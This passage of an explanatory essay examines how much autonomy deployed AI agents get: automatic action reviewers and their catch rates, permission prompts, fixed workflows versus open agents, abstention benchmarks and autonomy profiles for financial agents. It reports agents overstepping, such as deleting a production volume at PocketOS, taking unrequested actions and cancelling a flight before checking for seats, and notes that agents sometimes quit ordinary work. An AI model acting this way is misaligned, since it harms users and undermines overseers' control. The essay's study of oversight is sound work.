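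Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The sandbox accounts for almost all of the reduction relative to reviewing every action, since it removed 93% of the decisions.

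The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. It receives tool output and the messages the agent shows the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. That should help it work out who owns a branch, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text in files and messages. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

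OpenAI reports that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This figure can't be compared with the 83% that Claude Code's classifier stopped, because Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI generated its own. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or a false-alarm rate for actions known to be safe. The 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had approved, and some users may have approved them without looking. Tests by and for both companies found that automatic reviewers stop most deliberate attacks but aren't guaranteed to stop them all.

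Auto-review does not check actions that the sandbox permits, even harmful ones. Qu and colleagues tested a folder cleanup in which the folder to be tidied contained a file with the only copy of the production passwords. Codex would normally let the agent delete that file without asking permission. Claude Code would send a shell command that deletes the file to the classifier, whose default rules cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier might still mistake the request to tidy up for consent to delete the file.

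### Asking about plans or writing rules in advance

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and users see far fewer plans than commands. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a change, so the higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they spot danger in them. Even a reasonable plan to "remove unused storage" might lead to a command that deletes the wrong volume.

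Yan also had people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action separately.

The rules caused few of these failures. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the run. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A rule helps only if the user is willing to decide in advance, and most people wanted to see the particular case first.

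For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Its testers did badly, but checking one planned database migration is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. The prompt would also need to show more than a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that they care about an action's consequences and whether they can reverse it, and suggests that prompts should show both. At PocketOS, such a prompt would have shown the user that the request would delete a volume and that the programming interface offered no way to undo it.

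## How much should a deployed agent decide for itself?

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. A courier takes 35 days to deliver a parcel, and the customer asks for a refund on day 40. Whether the customer gets it may depend on how much the shop's agent can decide for itself.

In a fixed workflow, code chooses the steps and uses the model for some of them. The model finds the order number in a customer's late refund request. Code looks up the order, counts the days since purchase and rejects the request, and the model writes a polite refusal. An open agent chooses its own steps. It might check the courier's records, see that the parcel arrived too late for the customer to meet the deadline, and pay the refund. It might also pay someone who only claims that the parcel was late.

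The fixed workflow is much easier to test. If it makes three yes-or-no checks, it has at most eight paths, and a tester can try them all. An open agent that makes six calls, choosing from ten tools each time, has a million (10^6) possible sequences, not counting variations in the details of each call. The workflow is also easier to audit, because its log records which check a request failed.

But when a fixed workflow meets an unforeseen case, it makes the same mistake every time. If a strike delays 1,000 parcels, the workflow will turn away all 1,000 customers unless somebody changes the rule. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) argues for an open agent in work like customer service, where people correct what they said earlier and the agent may have to revise a decision. For assigning customs codes to goods, *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) argues for fixed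 steps, because the stages of that job are stable and known in advance.

A shop can also combine the two by letting the model investigate but having code reject any late refund unless the courier's records confirm the delay. This customer would then get the money, though a customer who missed the deadline because of a hospital stay would still need another rule or a person to approve the refund.

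### Measured comparisons

Four studies from 2026 compare more fixed designs with less fixed ones. The more fixed design was cheaper in all four, but neither kind was always more accurate.

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows with open agents on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and planning, using the same model and tools. The fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 tasks, while the open agents scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The fixed workflows did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, including tax calculations (0.50 against 0.15). On τ-bench's retail tasks, which most resemble the refund, the open agent scored slightly higher (0.56 against 0.52).

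This comparison is probably biased toward the fixed workflows. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them, but gave the open agents a default prompt that left out the workflows' procedure. An open agent may do much better if its prompt includes that procedure.

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guiding Claude Sonnet 4.5 through customer service procedures. One put the whole procedure in the prompt, and the other used LangGraph, a framework that gave the model one step at a time. Each design handled 200 simulated conversations per procedure.

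| Procedure | Failed, whole procedure in prompt | Failed, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom technical support | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 5.0% | 17.0% |

Putting the whole procedure in the prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. A Claude model judged the conversations, but GPT-4.1 also preferred the prompt version on most measures and never significantly preferred the LangGraph version. However, the LangGraph version still used the model to choose the next step at each branch, and many of its failures came from wrong choices there. Code that compares a date with a deadline wouldn't make that kind of mistake. The judges scored conversation quality, so the results don't show which design is less likely to pay a refund it shouldn't.

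Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, translated old business programs into a modern language using either a fixed order of steps or an order chosen by the model, with identical prompts and tools. The fixed order used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. The paper also emphasises its stability, but accuracy at the 5th percentile of runs was only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher. The share of runs that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the model chose the order, which may matter more to an operator who needs a working program.

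A model can also write the fixed workflow itself. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write workflows for 650 business procedures before the models saw any customer's data. Every model was more accurate when it worked step by step instead, but the gap was 40.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on. Working step by step also took about 23 times as many model calls, partly because each workflow was used for about five cases. Opus's workflows still produced both the right changes and the right final output in only 32.3% of cases. An operator would have to test such a workflow before using it, though a simple validity check would catch many of the errors before anything runs.

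### Salesforce's move towards fixed steps

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents. In its earlier version, the model made every decision as it went along. Salesforce says the same request could therefore lead to different actions after a small change in the wording, the prompt or the model version. A bank couldn't show an inspector that every loan application had gone through the same process. Even a simple exchange also needed at least three model calls.

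Early agents relied heavily on prompts such as "do X, then Y, then Z". According to ben Izzy, in *Agentforce's Agent Script*, such prompts were hard to trust once they controlled security or critical operations. Salesforce responded with Agent Script, a language in which developers write fixed logic and instructions for the model in the same file. Winkelmeyer (2025) wrote on the company's developer blog that Agent Script was still in a pilot in October 2025, and the new Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. Developers can still choose how much of an agent's behavior to fix in advance. Salesforce lists six levels of control, and at the lowest the model picks its actions without any instructions.

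Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer. Code checks the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. The transfer tool doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until every check passes, so no customer can talk the model into using it before then. The model still handles the conversation, for instance by explaining how much more money the customer needs in the account.

Fixed logic can contain mistakes too. If the condition for using a tool is still true after the model has used it, the model may call the tool again and again, so Salesforce tells developers to have code block the tool after its first use. Without that block, an agent could make the same bank transfer twice. The example also has a weakness that Salesforce doesn't mention. When an amount is over the limit, the agent offers to split it into several transfers, so the limit does little to stop a large mistaken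 payment unless code also tracks the total.

Salesforce recommends writing decisions as code wherever possible, but warns that an agent whose boundaries are too rigid can't handle the variety of real conversations. It suggests leaving open-ended support and low-stakes questions to the model. The company has a product to sell and gives no error rates from before and after the change, so its account is better evidence of what business customers wanted than of how much Agent Script helped.

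### When to ask

An agent that isn't sure about a refund can ask a person, but people's time costs money. Let p be the probability that the action is intended, h the cost of a mistake, c the cost of asking and d the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches. If the agent acts without asking, it loses (1 − p)h on average. If it asks, it pays c, and the mistakes that the reviewer misses cost (1 − d)(1 − p)h. Asking is cheaper when

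c + (1 − d)(1 − p)h < (1 − p)h,

which simplifies to

d(1 − p)h > c.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a $1,000 refund is correct, and asking a reviewer costs $2. A perfect reviewer would save 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 on average, so the agent should ask. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would save only $1.36 on average, which is less than the cost of asking.

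That doesn't make the refund safe, because acting without asking still loses $10 on average. If reviewers miss many mistakes and those mistakes are expensive, the operator may do better to forbid the action or make it reversible. The rule also treats d as fixed, but people who have answered many prompts tend to catch fewer mistakes, so an unnecessary question can make later ones less useful. It also ignores the good actions that reviewers wrongly reject, which make asking more expensive.

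How confident an agent should be before acting alone depends on the stakes. Rearranging the rule shows that the agent should ask when p is below 1 − c/(dh). If the reviewer is perfect and a question costs $2, the agent should ask about a $1,000 refund when its confidence is below 99.8%, but about a $20 refund only when it is below 90%. A single threshold for every action will therefore produce too many questions about small matters or too few about large ones.

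By asking a question, the agent can also learn what to do instead. If a customer with two orders writes "send it back", the answer identifies the right order. The expected benefit of such an answer is its value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work in statistics and decision theory from 1956 and 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh this benefit against the burden on the user. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for the user's ability to correct the agent after it acts, which makes asking less valuable the easier a mistake is to correct, as with a draft email.

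All of these methods need a realistic estimate of p. Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time. With the weak reviewer, it would calculate that asking saves $1.36 and decide not to ask. Asking would actually save 0.136 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $6.80, so it should have asked.

The agent also needs discrimination, the ability to tell its doubtful cases from its safe ones. If 95 of 100 refunds of $1,000 are certainly correct and the other five each have an 80% chance of being correct, the average is 99%. An agent that reports 99% for every refund would never ask the weak reviewer. An agent that could pick out the five doubtful ones would spend $10 on questions and save 5 × 0.136 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $136. In the Princeton tests, most models were poor at picking out their own failures. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a test copy will also underestimate h.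 So for serious actions, it is safer for the operator to decide in advance when the agent must ask.

### Experiments on asking and abstaining

Agents tend to carry on unless firmly told to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 tasks, in which the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. Telling the agents they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a 0-to-3 scale. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

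The models responded very differently to the stronger instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 was already the safest without the instruction and quit 12%, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The small loss of helpfulness may be misleading, because most models scored about 1 out of 3 or less to begin with and their scores had little room to fall. Every task was also risky by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

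*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in one detail that means the agent should refuse or ask. For example, two records might disagree about which version of a document is approved. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

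The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping when they should, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest, and each model attempted each task only once.

Some agents objected only after they had done the damage. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook the customer on the next one might cancel first, discover that no suitable seat was available, and then report the problem. A rule about the order of steps could prevent this failure, but an agent that is good at abstaining could also stop in situations that no rule covers.

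### How people grant autonomy

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it.)

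Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. At PocketOS, a user watching the screen would have had at most nine seconds to step in.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

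Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' own agents. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. The figures are rough because a Claude model classified the calls and couldn't see everything that happened outside them. They also date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default.

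### Releasing an agent by degrees

An operator can give an agent more autonomy for some actions than for others. *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, sorts actions by risk and reversibility. The agent does some on its own, does others and notifies a person, and waits for approval before the rest. Treating every action alike either slows down routine work or lets serious decisions through without review.

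Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a more detailed scheme for banks and other financial firms. The working draft, from September 2026, describes a document for each deployed agent that states how independently it works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Its five levels of autonomy could apply to refunds like this:

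| Level | What the agent does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Summarises the case for a clerk |
| T1 | Carries out single actions when a person requests them | Drafts a reply for the clerk to send |
| T2 | Works through several steps, with approval for each important action | Prepares a refund for the clerk to approve |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks when unsure | Pays ordinary refunds and hands over unusual ones |
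| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | Pays refunds up to a cap that it can't exceed |

The level depends on what happens in practice, so if the clerk at T2 approves everything without reading it, the agent counts as T3. To check, the firm can occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal and see whether the clerk catches it, with software ready to block the action if the clerk approves it. This test also gives the operator an estimate of d for the rule about asking.

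An agent's risk depends on what it does as well as how much autonomy it has. The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. Judged by actions alone, an agent that reads records without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. An operator might therefore let an agent answer questions at T4 but handle refunds only at T2.

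The operator could use the rule for asking to decide how large a refund the agent can pay by itself. If a mistake costs the amount of the refund, asking is worthwhile only for refunds above c/(d(1 − p)). With a $2 question, a perfect reviewer and 99% accuracy, that is $200. To support the 99% figure, the operator could have a clerk check the agent's first 300 decisions. If all are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%, since an agent with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The operator should also cap the total the agent can refund per day, because customers who find a way to get an undeserved refund may use it repeatedly or tell others.

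Before release, the agent must also meet minimum standards, which Hsu and colleagues call floors. If it fails one, the firm can't issue the profile, however good the average results are. For an agent that reviews possible financial crime, the floors include never inventing a fact in a report and never trying to make a regulatory filing. These floors keep a good average from hiding a rare, serious failure, but only if the test is long enough to catch it. The draft leaves most numerical thresholds and the number of runs to whoever writes the test plan.

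Changes to the agent can make a profile invalid. In one of the draft's examples, a supplier releases a new version of the model behind a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. New tools, broader credentials and weaker controls can also require a retest. The profiles in two other examples expire after a month even if nothing changes. AWS advises comparing a new version of a prompt with the old one before moving live traffic to it. Retesting is simpler for a fixed workflow, because a new model can affect only the steps that use it.

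The scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that agents with a profile cause fewer incidents. At the first level of assurance, the firm describes its own agent and nobody tests it. At the second, the firm runs its own tests, and only the third requires an independent assessor. Testing could still reveal a credential with more power than the firm intended. At PocketOS, testing the domain-management token on a disposable copy of the system would have shown that it could delete volumes.

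Model fees are unlikely to be the main obstacle to regular retesting. Ruling out a disaster rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, which would cost about $211 at the $7.03 per 100 retail tasks that Kumar and colleagues paid for their open agent. Writing thousands of realistic refund cases and deciding the right answer for each would take far more work.
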